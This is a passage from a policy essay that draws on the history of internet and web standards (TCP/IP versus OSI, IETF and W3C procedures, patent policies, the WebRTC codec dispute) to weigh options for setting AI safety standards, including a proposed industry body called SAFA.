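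OSI's slow procedure mattered less than people often claim. Mulvenna and Boland estimate that a standard could take five years or more, with "a seemingly endless round of ballots". But TCP/IP was slow too. Postel dates the start of work on it to 1973, ten years before the cut-off. The OSI committee held its first full meeting in 1978, and GOSIP took effect twelve years later. In the meantime, TCP/IP's users had a network they could use and correct.

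In 1990 the trade guide *2750 GOSIP* still predicted that OSI would eventually replace TCP/IP, but acknowledged that TCP/IP had a "massive installed base". That installed base explains why OSI could not catch up then, but not how TCP/IP got ahead. In February 1983 the official table of hosts held only 328 addresses, a lead that a finished and affordable OSI could have overtaken. By 1988 vendors were selling computers with TCP/IP included, and the lead was much harder to close.

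Free documents helped TCP/IP spread. The IETF put its standards online, while ISO sold its standards on paper, one copy at a time. But buying a standard costs far less than building what it describes. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate "but it is expensive". He was comparing it with TCP/IP software that a company could simply load.

Incumbents obstructed OSI as well. IBM's head of standards steered the early discussions to suit the company, and John Day, a member of the American delegation, recalled in a 2008 book that IBM's people played the other delegates "like a violin". That is one participant's memory thirty years later, and IBM had invested heavily in OSI by the mid-1980s. The telephone engineers probably did more lasting damage, because their virtual circuits stayed in the OSI standards. But the American profile settled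 on Pouzin's approach and made virtual circuits optional, so the split over them cannot be the main reason American agencies didn't use OSI.

We can't separate the effects of six causes using one contest, especially when several of them contributed to each other. The best candidate for the main cause is the free software in machines that people were already buying, because it came early and produced much of the installed base. The 1983 order had already given that software a network to run on.

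### Was openness the problem?

Russell blames OSI's failure on its openness. ISO's rules let any interested party take part in the design, which invited incompatible visions and disruptive tactics. Delegates argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". Bachman saw the danger at the outset, asking in 1978 how anyone could get ten competing computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations to agree in the foreseeable future. Cerf and Kahn, by contrast, worked with contractors whom their own agency paid, and were sheltered from international politics.

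TCP/IP's history fits this. A small, closed and well-funded group made the main design decisions before the open IETF existed. The IETF began three years after the cut-off. Only a few people attended its first meetings, but attendance had passed 700 by 1996. Mulvenna and Boland add that even in the 1990s North Americans dominated the IETF, so it had fewer interests to satisfy.

But Russell conflates the right to attend with the power to block. The NIST paper blames the power to block, because the need for consensus had stopped the international bodies from restricting options. A committee open to everyone could still have had a rule for choosing one design over another. OSI's members had rival products and no such rule, so they included both designs.

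The IETF found it hard to replace its own working design. In July 1992, with the Internet facing a shortage of addresses, several of its leaders suggested considering protocols developed for OSI, which had more address space. Hundreds of engineers protested and replaced the leaders. At the meeting where they protested, David Clark of MIT told them that they rejected kings, presidents and voting, and believed instead in "rough consensus and running code", a slogan that people still quote. The engineers defined their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996, but by 2013 it carried only about 1% of Internet traffic.

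The history of TCP/IP and OSI doesn't support the lesson that Clark's slogan has encouraged, that standards should grow from the bottom up and governments should keep out. In 1983 the Defense Department ordered the switch to TCP/IP. OSI was developed in meetings of competing companies and national delegations rather than imposed from above, and governments only later ordered people to buy it. Who gave the orders mattered less than how they were enforced and prepared for. The Defense Department controlled the network, so hosts that kept the old protocol lost their connections. It also had working software and rehearsed the change. GOSIP covered only purchases, and it allowed the competing product.

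The 1983 order was also much easier to carry out, with about 200 hosts to convert and one sponsor in charge. GOSIP applied to the purchases of a whole government and would have had to displace software that already worked. A strict ban on TCP/IP in 1990 might have led agencies to adopt OSI, or it might have left them with products that could not do the job.

### Choosing for AI safety

TCP/IP and OSI both existed to connect computers, and the pressure to connect helped TCP/IP spread. Most safety standards lack that pressure, so the case is no evidence that a good safety test would spread by itself once it worked. It is better evidence about when to set a standard, and about the difference between buying a technology and using it.

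#### Codify or design ahead?

Codifying what developers already do can be risky, because existing practice may be poor or may suit the most established developers. In 1976, for example, the telephone companies standardised the kind of network they preferred as X.25. TCP/IP, by contrast, was well ahead of commercial practice, but its designers had ten years to try it on a small network before anyone made it compulsory, and errors there affected a few hundred hosts at most.

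A drafter of an AI test method can follow the same course. If developers' current tests for, say, help with cyberattacks are weak, writing them into a standard would give weak tests official approval. A public institute could instead pay a few developers and outside laboratories to run a stronger test on real models, publish the code, and finish the standard only after two laboratories get similar results from the same model. As with the Unix funding, it could also pay to have the test built into the evaluation software that developers already use.

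This costs more at the start than setting up a committee, and the group that builds the test will have great influence over what it measures. TCP/IP had the same problem. If the group is small and closed, outsiders need a chance to reject the design during the trial, before a government relies on it, because it will be too late to change much once everyone has the software.

Limits on conduct are harder to try out because a rule such as "do not release a model that can do X" can't be run as software. A working example would need a developer that has held back a model under the rule and an outsider who could check that it did. If nobody can produce such an example, the drafters don't yet know whether anyone can comply with the rule or verify compliance.

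#### Mandate before or after?

A government that mandates a standard before anyone has built it is relying on the mandate to get products made. This failed with GOSIP. The 1983 order to move the ARPANET to TCP/IP suggests that it can work under the right conditions. Haughney gave notice thirty months ahead, when many hosts had no TCP/IP software, and the deadline probably hurried some of that software along. ARPANET hosts had to adopt the new protocol to stay connected, but under GOSIP federal agencies could go on buying TCP/IP, so vendors had no urgent need to finish their OSI products.

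For AI safety there is also a strong argument against waiting. A few more years of incompatible computers did limited harm, but a serious AI accident could happen while engineers are still improving the test. The history of networks doesn't show how much of that risk is worth accepting for a better standard, but it does suggest splitting the decision. A legislature can set the duty and the date early, for example by requiring developers to test for certain dangers from a given January, and leave the method open until a trial has shown which one works. If no method is ready by that date, developers still have to meet the duty and show what they did instead.

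The order should also require developers to use the standard and specify how their use will be verified. An AI equivalent of GOSIP would require developers to hold a certificate or publish a safety policy, and they could comply while releasing models as before. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, carries this risk. A better order would require developers to report test results for the model they released, the date of the test, and any change they made because of it.

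Exceptions need the same care. In the 1983 switch to TCP/IP, an administrator had to say when an exception would end, and everyone could see the list of exceptions. Under GOSIP, agencies could avoid the purpose of the rule without asking for an exception. A safety standard that lets a developer use "an equivalent method" indefinitely allows the same evasion, unless someone has to approve the method and the approval expires.

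The most promising place to copy the 1983 switch directly is a format for AI incident reports, because the regulator receives the reports and can decide which formats to accept. It could give developers free software for producing the new format, accept both formats for a year, rehearse the switch a few times, and then refuse reports in the old format. The duty to report would still need separate enforcement.

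Safety tests have no such natural gate, but a government can build one for the AI systems it uses itself. It could require test results in every procurement contract, much as GOSIP required OSI, but the results might go unused. If its networks instead blocked any model without a current result, a developer that skipped the test would lose the government as a customer when its last result expired, whatever the contract said.

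## Choose the body that writes the standard

The choice of body determines who may change a standard's text, who can object and how long the standard takes to finish. The largest developers have a lot of influence over this choice, because a standard that they refuse to work on may never reach their products. The table compares five existing options with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), the industry authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning.

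| | Who may join | Cost | Who decides | Who can appeal | Typical time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Free online for those who can't pay; a fee for on-site meetings | Working group by rough consensus, then a steering group | Anyone taking part | About three years |
| W3C | Member organisations, staff, invited experts | Yearly dues, €7,800 for most non-profits | Working group by consensus, then member review | Anyone, by formal objection | Often three years or more |
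| ISO/IEC's AI committee (SC 42) | Experts whom national bodies appoint | Varies by country | National bodies, by vote | National bodies | About three years |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (Europe) | Experts whom European national bodies appoint | Varies by country | National bodies, by weighted vote | Mainly national bodies | About three years |
| Government institute | Nobody joins; outsiders may comment | Free | Officials | Usually nobody, unless the text becomes binding | 18 months for NIST's AI risk framework |
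| Industry authority (SAFA) | Undecided | Undecided; the labs would probably pay | Undecided | Not announced | No record yet |

The times are rough and don't all start from the same point. McQuistin and colleagues found that the IETF's median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. NIST asked the public for ideas on its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and published it in January 2023, but it contains no tests or thresholds. The European committee missed its deadline of the end of April 2025 for delivering its AI Act standards.

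Individuals can also appeal more easily in some standards bodies than in others. Someone who thinks an IETF chair has misjudged a working group's consensus can complain to the chair's supervisor, then to the steering group, then to the Internet Architecture Board, all without an employer's permission. An engineer who loses an argument in an ISO committee has to persuade a national body to appeal, and that body may have voted for the text.

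The IETF is a good choice for a format, such as one for reporting AI incidents, because the engineers who would build it can take part directly. It is a poor choice for limits on conduct, since many of its participants work for companies the limits would bind. ISO/IEC already has the management standard, and it gives every participating country a vote. The European committee's standards can give firms a legal presumption that they comply with the AI Act. A government institute is the best fit for a test that requires access to unreleased models or secret information about weapons.

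A government institute has its own weaknesses. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American institute that tests advanced models, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Government control also doesn't guarantee an open text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI labs objected in August that the government was keeping its rules for evaluating models private. Critics feared that the secrecy would give some companies a head start.

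Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give government a much larger role. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as the government already does for nuclear materials, and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, a third of the time NIST took to produce a framework without any. They would also need to run trials in that time, or they would repeat the government's mistake with OSI.

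### How SAFA came about

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, began the public discussion on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* he asked the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

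Industry would provide most of the money. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "frontier", whichever country it came from and whether or not its developer released it openly. Other models would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for attempts to deceive and for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The labs would help write the early tests, but the body would later build its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the labs. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026),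 that he wanted a majority of independent board members and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

Kahn lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the proposal's supporters, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a government agency that could block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a body of this kind under the SEC, a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

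That federal version stalled. The administration circulated a draft executive order, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, but the order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had raised objections in an August phone call with President Trump. A White House official described him as opposed to the regulator, but another source told reporters that he asked only for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026).

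The White House was also weighing a weaker model. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, favoured voluntary labels like the film industry's age ratings, which he argued had prevented more intrusive government action. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run the new body under either model.

The companies then went ahead by themselves. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". He said these would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. Six days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create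 an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* made public the body's tentative name, SAFA. The companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that report, gives the fullest public account of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources to do enough.

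The group was considering former officials from both parties for the top posts, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who had been President Biden's science adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on its list.

SAFA would decide which models count as frontier, and its membership rules were still undecided. Meta and many developers of open models (those that anyone can download) were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though they could be included later if they developed a sufficiently capable model. Stan adds that the companies hadn't set out any enforcement powers.

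### Why FINRA can enforce its rules

FINRA's power comes from a statute. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC and discipline their members, and since 1983 a firm that trades securities with the public has had to belong to one. In practice FINRA is the only one a firm can join, so a firm that it expels loses its business. 张 explains in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* that FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms and about 630,000 people, is funded by their fees, and has to submit its rule changes to the SEC. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

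Government supervision also limits FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that could shut a company out of its market without government oversight would be on even weaker legal ground.

SAFA, as the companies planned it in September, would have neither the statute nor the compulsory membership. It could withhold a certificate or expel a member, but the expelled developer could keep selling the same model to the same customers. In the safety-test game, where a firm gains 1 by skipping a test, expulsion deters the firm only if it would lose more than 1, for example because big customers insist on SAFA's certificate. Hassabis told Axios that the "frontier" label would carry prestige, but a lab at the top of every ranking doesn't need it.

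The analogy is also weak because FINRA supervises how brokers behave and plays almost no part in approving new investment products, as 凤凰网 notes in *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026). Hassabis wants a body that tests each new model before release. SAFA would therefore do a job on which FINRA's experience offers little guidance, without the legal power that FINRA has for its own job.

Even with that power, FINRA has a reputation for leniency. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said fines were so low that some large firms found paying them cheaper than complying. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, while SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits and used only public information, so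 FINRA may have had good reasons to spare some of the 13. Bennett's complaint is harder to dismiss because he had run enforcement.

### The case for SAFA and the charge against it

The best argument for SAFA is that it could start soon. The federal version had stalled, and 李 reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. An industry body can also pay enough to hire people who know how to test these models. In the safety-test game, all the firms gain from joint inspection, so the labs have a selfish reason to pay for it. If SAFA's tests worked for a year, a legislature could then make them compulsory, an order that worked for TCP/IP. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules when Hassabis proposed them, but wanted a precise timetable for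 making them mandatory, with independent audits.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He objected to who writes the guardrails and "whose interests the rules are protecting", not to guardrails themselves.

Economists call the tactic he fears "raising rivals' costs." A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its competitors more. Suppose SAFA requires an audit that costs $10 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, and one with $50 million would spend 20%. If the smaller firm leaves the market, the larger one may recover the cost of its audit from the customers it gains.

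Hassabis's plan addresses this by exempting every model below the frontier threshold, and Lehane likewise wants the duties to fall on a handful of rich laboratories. But SAFA would set the threshold. If it chose one just below a fast-growing rival's next model, that rival would face the full cost just as it began to compete.

Rules can also favour one way of doing business. Lehane thinks industry standards should begin with developers monitoring what their models do and reporting serious misbehaviour. A company that runs its models on its own computers can monitor both its own use and its customers'. A developer that releases a model for download can monitor its internal use, but not what other people do with the model on their machines. A monitoring rule that covered all use would therefore exclude open models without mentioning them. The rule might still be right if unmonitored use is the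 danger. To tell a safety rule from a barrier to competitors, a drafter can ask whether a competitor could meet the same goal another way, and whether the text allows it.

### The antitrust questions

Competitors who agree to limit what they sell risk breaking American antitrust law, whatever their motive. SAFA's planned tasks carry different degrees of this risk. Agreeing on how to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks is ordinary standards work, but agreeing on when each company will release its next model limits supply. The slowdown that Hassabis wanted his standards body to be able to coordinate carries the higher risk, unless a government orders or supervises it. An agreement that cloud companies will refuse to host untested models might carry it too, because the excluded developers could call it a boycott.

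American antitrust law gives standards organisations some protection. Under the statute that O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung cite, a court can't condemn such an organisation's work automatically and must weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. They argued, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, that this makes standard-setting a less risky way for labs to work together on safety. But the statute doesn't protect the companies that take part, and it covers only organisations whose procedures include openness, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decision by consensus. A SAFA controlled by three companies would have trouble meeting these requirements, so an open membership rule would help it in court as well as with its critics.

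A Supreme Court case shows why the procedures matter. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its model electrical code, which many American states and cities write into law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting. The change failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Court held that the steel makers had no immunity from antitrust law. They had followed the association's rules, which let anyone buy a vote by joining shortly before the meeting.

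The loss of federal oversight weakens SAFA's position. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. A body that reported to the SEC could have tried the same defence, but one that the labs run alone can't. But the companies may not need a special exemption for most of the work. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that the debate over an antitrust waiver understates what labs can already do together, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

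SAFA's safest course would be to publish test methods and results and let each developer decide alone how to respond. But SAFA would then lose its power to stop a release. If the labs want a body with that power, they need a legislature to create it.

### When vendors take a standard elsewhere

Vendors that lose an argument in one body can carry it to another. HTML, the language of web pages, changed hands in this way.

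In June 2004 the W3C held a workshop on web applications. The W3C then planned to replace HTML with XHTML 2, a stricter language that would not work with existing pages. Mozilla and Opera, two browser makers, proposed extending HTML instead and lost a straw poll 14 to 8. Within days, people from Mozilla, Opera and Apple set up their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), and began writing the next version of HTML.

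The W3C couldn't make browsers support XHTML 2. In 2007 it adopted the WHATWG's draft as the starting point for its own HTML work, and in 2009 it decided to close its XHTML 2 group. The two bodies then published competing versions of HTML for several years. In May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop writing its own version, and the WHATWG has maintained the standard since then. Anyone may propose a change, but an editor decides, and disputes go to a steering group made up of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

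The browser makers were probably right to oppose XHTML 2, which would have broken a great many pages. Their interests also matched the public's, since a browser that displays pages badly loses users. But their rebellion succeeded because they built the browsers. Anyone else would have failed even with a good proposal, and the browser makers might well have succeeded with a bad one if they had all backed it.

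The banks had less success with TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. Under older versions, a bank could configure its servers so that one long-lived key could decrypt all their traffic. Its staff could then copy traffic inside its data centres and decrypt it later to look for fraud or faults. The IETF's design for TLS 1.3 ended this by making each connection use fresh keys, so that a thief who steals a server's key can't read traffic recorded earlier. In September 2016 an American financial industry group asked the IETF to keep the old method. Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer, replied that the answer was no, because "We're trying to build a more secure internet".

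Supporters of the banks' request returned with other designs. In March 2018 the working group considered one that would have let a server share its keys with an approved third party, but found no consensus to work on it. The IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without any such feature. In October the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members are mostly companies, published a variant called eTLS in which the server reuses one key, so anyone who holds that key can decrypt recorded traffic. The IETF objected that the name might lead users to think they had TLS's protection, and ETSI renamed the variant Enterprise Transport Security in 2019.

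The ETSI variant gave banks a published standard to cite, but it did not weaken TLS 1.3 for everyone else. The banks control their own data centres but not the browsers, so they could change only their own end of the connection.

Like the browser makers, an AI developer builds the product that the standard covers and can follow whichever text it likes. Large developers can already choose among many standards bodies. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists OpenAI's involvement in nine organisations, including ISO/IEC's AI committee, the IETF and the Appia Foundation, a new body that OpenAI helped to found. Such work is normal for a large company and often useful. But a university or a small firm can't follow a dispute through nine organisations, so some objectors drop out each time the dispute moves.

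Drafters should therefore find out early which companies could ignore the text, and what would persuade them to follow it. If a government accepts only one incident-report format, writing a rival one elsewhere is pointless. Drafters should also register the standard's name as a trademark and allow its use only for products that follow the full text. Others could still write a weaker variant, but they couldn't use the original's name to give it credibility.

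### Counting who holds the seats

O'Keefe and colleagues see a higher risk of capture as a main drawback of relying on standards bodies, because industry employees fill so many of the seats. An outsider can measure this by listing employers separately for the chairs, who decide when the group has reached consensus; the editors, who write the text; and the attendees, who argue and show support. A company with few attendees can still have great influence if it employs the editor.

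Stated affiliations can understate a developer's share of a group. Suppose a group has 40 regular attendees and one developer employs 6 of them, or 15%. If another 6 are independent consultants who work mainly for that developer, its share is 30%. Employees of subsidiaries should also be counted under the parent company. Whoever does the count should then compare the result with a baseline, such as the developer's share of the models in use, because a company that makes half the products could reasonably supply many of the experts. A sudden rise before a contested vote is more suspicious than a high but steady share. In the conduit case, a count of new members before the meeting would have exposed the plan.

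The studies that found concentration at the IETF and the W3C measured different things. At the IETF, McQuistin and colleagues used the affiliations of people whose documents were published. Their figures leave out chairs and everyone who blocked a document or failed to get one published. At the W3C, Xavier and colleagues counted the people whom organisations had listed as participants, some of whom may never have spoken.

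The main count of who sits on JTC 21, the European AI committee, comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), it sorted 143 members by employer and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

This is weaker evidence of capture than the campaigners suggest. The IETF, which many people treat as the model of openness, had a similar share of people from business in its 2025 survey. The four American companies together held at least 13 of the 143 seats, about 9%, and national bodies, not the members, cast the final votes. But outsiders don't know whom the consultants work for, and companies may still dominate the drafting. A list of editors and the changes each one made would show companies' influence better than a list of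 members.

### Defences, and whether they work

Disclosure is the easiest defence, and the others depend on it. A body can require participants to state who employs them and, if they are consultants, who pays for their time. The IETF has long printed authors' affiliations on its documents, which let researchers count them and see how concentrated authorship was. But disclosure did not prevent concentration there, and the largest employers' share of authors grew between 2001 and 2020.

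A cap on seats per employer directly limits a company's influence. The IETF fills its leadership posts through a nominating committee, whose ten voting members it draws at random from volunteers. No more than two may have the same employer, so no company holds more than a fifth of the votes. Volunteers must also have a record of taking part, which makes it hard to pack the committee at short notice. The cap doesn't apply to working-group chairs or editors, so it isn't evidence of what a cap on those posts would do. An AI safety body could start with a limit of one chair per employer in each group and one editor per employer for each document. It would have to count a consultant's main client as an employer, or companies would get around the limit by hiring consultants.

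Funded seats pay for people who couldn't otherwise attend. The EU already supports organisations that speak for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms in European standards work, although they don't have a vote on the final text. Companies and consultancies still made up more than half of JTC 21. At the W3C, a few organisations dominate the restricted groups more than the groups that anyone may join, which hints that cost matters. But the open groups can't issue standards, so big companies have less reason to fill them, and that could explain part of the gap.

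Hassabis's main safeguard is an independent majority on the board, and FINRA already has one. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones. They add that concerns persist about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift as a result. FINRA's low fines suggest that an independent majority is not enough by itself, though a board full of brokers might have set them even lower.

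Nguyen and colleagues would go further and separate the funding. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, but not for writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". They compare labs that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis, when many ratings proved far too generous. Their plan addresses the conflict of interest better than a cap on seats does, since an editor from a neutral employer can still depend on a developer's grant. But it needs a government or foundation willing to pay for years. Evaluators would also still depend on developers for model access, which companies now grant release by release and under confidentiality agreements. A body that wants to test what it chooses and publish what it finds should get both rights in writing before it accepts its first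 model.

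## Settle patents, licences and access to the text

A standards body should fix its patent terms before technical work starts, because a patent holder can charge more once people have adopted the standard. In the protocol game, building a protocol costs a firm 3 and is worth 10 if the other firm builds it too. Suppose a company holds a patent on that protocol, and a free design worth 9 costs the same to build. While the two firms are still choosing, the patent holder can charge each of them at most 1, because at a higher price they would take the free design. After both have built the patented protocol, they can't recover the 3 they spent, and a firm that switches alone has nobody to connect to, so the patent holder can charge almost 10.

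Even a weak patent claim can delay work on a standard. In the late 1990s, the W3C was developing P3P, a format for website privacy policies that software could read, when a vendor demanded a royalty. Daniel Weitzner, who edited the W3C's patent policy, recalled in Computerworld's *W3C seeks royalty-free standards* that this put many people off the work because the money would go to one company. Work resumed after a legal analysis removed the threat, according to InternetNews' *W3C Publishes Patent Policy Draft*. The episode led the W3C to start a working group on patents in October 1999.

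### Disclosure at the IETF, free licences at the W3C

The IETF makes participants disclose patents but doesn't set the price of licences. *Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology* (Bradner and Contreras, 2017) requires people who take part in a discussion to disclose any patent they know of that may cover the technology and that they, their employer or their sponsor can enforce. They don't have to search for patents, but the rule also covers patents that a person in their job would reasonably be expected to know about, so an employer can't avoid it by not telling its engineers about its patents. Disclosures must give patent numbers where they exist. A vague statement that a company may own something relevant doesn't count unless the company also promises free licences. An engineer whose employer forbids disclosure must stay out of the discussion.

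Patent holders may state what licence they will offer, and that promise is irrevocable and binds later owners of the patent. The working group usually prefers technology that is free to use, but it can choose a patented design if it thinks the design is good enough to justify the cost. The IETF doesn't judge whether a patent is valid.

Under the W3C's current patent policy, working-group participants agree in advance to license any patents that an implementer of the group's standard can't avoid infringing, free of charge and for the life of those patents. A participant can exclude a patent within 150 days of the first public draft by giving the patent's number and the part of the text it covers. If a later draft adds material, participants get another 60 days to exclude patents on that material. A company that excludes a patent may stay in the group.

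| | IETF | W3C |
|---|---|---|
| What participants owe | Disclosure of patents they know of | A free licence, unless they exclude the patent in time |
| Licence terms | Optional to state, binding once stated | The same for everyone |
| What happens when a patent isn't free | The working group weighs cost against technical merit | An advisory group proposes designing around it, stopping work or, exceptionally, other terms |
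| Patent holders who stay away | No duty, though the IETF asks them to disclose | No duty to license |

The last row shows a serious weakness of both rules. The W3C's rule also gives a company that expects to earn royalties a reason not to join. But the exclusion window makes joining less risky, and if a company excludes a patent early in the work, the group has time to design around it.

### How the W3C got its rule

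The W3C nearly adopted a weaker policy. *W3C Patent Policy Framework* (Herman, Peterson and colleagues, 2001) proposed that each working group's charter should specify either royalty-free licensing or RAND terms, which allow fees. The group that wrote it came from Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Philips, Apple, the W3C and a law firm that the W3C had hired. They affirmed the Web's preference for free standards but wanted an alternative where royalty-free licences were impossible. Some in the group thought the Web would mature as telecommunications had, with standards that carried royalties. Others thought that even reasonable fees would threaten the Web's decentralised industry.

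The public response was overwhelmingly hostile. W3C's *Public Issues for Patent Policy Framework of 20010816* (2001) lists messages numbered above 750 for September and above 1,500 for October, though these include form letters, duplicates and messages on other subjects. Many writers said that fees would hurt open-source developers and split the Web into free and paid parts. Some accused the W3C of serving big business. A few defended RAND, saying that companies have to recover their research costs. The Open Source Initiative and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, also objected, although the foundation supported the draft's disclosure rules.

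The open-source objection was strong because a "non-discriminatory" fee does not affect everyone equally. A company that sells software can add the fee to its price, but a volunteer who gives software away has no sales revenue to cover it and can't count the copies, because anyone may make more.

In February 2002 the W3C removed the RAND option from its draft patent policy (W3C, *World Wide Web Consortium Releases New Draft of Patent Policy*, 2002). It also invited open-source members into the patent group and began publishing the group's minutes. It approved the royalty-free policy in May 2003 and revised it in February 2004. The final policy still lets an advisory group propose other terms in exceptional cases, but only after public comment and a review by members.

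The W3C gave up wider coverage to get free licences. The 2001 draft would have required every member to license essential patents on RAND terms, even if it never joined the group concerned, unless it opted out. The final policy gets better terms, but from fewer companies. The largest browser makers are still heavily represented in the W3C's groups, so the free-licence rule hasn't driven away the companies the W3C most needs.

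### The video codec dispute

Under its more flexible rule, the IETF struggled to set a standard for video calls in browsers. Two browsers can show each other video only if they share a codec, a method of compressing it. According to the IETF's meeting slides, the group working on browser calls had agreed by March 2012 that one codec should be mandatory, but not which one. H.264 was already common in phones and video equipment, but companies that used it could owe royalties to a pool of patent holders. Google offered its own codec, VP8, for free. Nine engineers from eight companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and Nokia, argued for H.264 in *H.264 as Mandatory to Implement Video Codec for WebRTC* (Burman, Isomaki and colleagues, 2014).

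Shortly before a November 2013 meeting, Cisco tried to break the deadlock by offering an H.264 module that anyone could use and promising to pay the licence fees. The group still failed to agree (Lazar, 2013). *WebRTC Video Processing and Codec Requirements* (Roach, 2014) tabulates the results of a straw poll that winter on 16 options. Requiring H.264 got 48% "yes" and 41% "no", while requiring VP8 got 41% "yes" and 42% "no". Only 9% said "yes" to requiring both, and 53% said "no".

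The group nevertheless settled on both. In November 2014 Adam Roach of Mozilla proposed that browsers and other products that follow the full specification should support both codecs, while products that only connect to them could choose. At the meeting, Apple's representative said Apple would not ship technology subject to a "type 3 declaration", a patent holder's notice to ISO that it refuses to license. Nokia had made one against VP8. According to the IETF's minutes, Harald Alvestrand of Google complained that the declaration named no patents, and another participant explained that ISO didn't require patent numbers. Without them, nobody could design around the patents. When the chair asked for a hum, more people hummed for the compromise than against it, and he declared rough consensus.

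Critics expected manufacturers to ignore the two-codec rule. Martin-Cocher (2014), in *confirming sense of the room*, endorsed an objection by Microsoft's Bernard Aboba that requiring two codecs would add fees and legal risk without making more products compatible. The IETF published the rule anyway in March 2016, in *WebRTC Video Processing and Codec Requirements* (Roach, 2016), which added that if one codec proved to be royalty-free, the group intended to make the other optional for products that aren't browsers. Apple's browser began supporting these calls in 2017 with H.264 alone and added VP8 in 2019, so the critics' prediction held for Apple for two years.

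Besides patents, the two sides disagreed about which codec phones could run without draining their batteries. Cisco's offer to pay the patent fees did not end the dispute, which suggests that fear of being sued mattered as well as the price. The W3C's rule wouldn't have removed that fear either, since it doesn't bind patent holders who stay outside the group.

### Who may read the standard

Copyright can also keep people from using a standard. ISO sells most of its texts, and Europe's standards bodies have long done the same. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has limited this practice where a standard has legal force.

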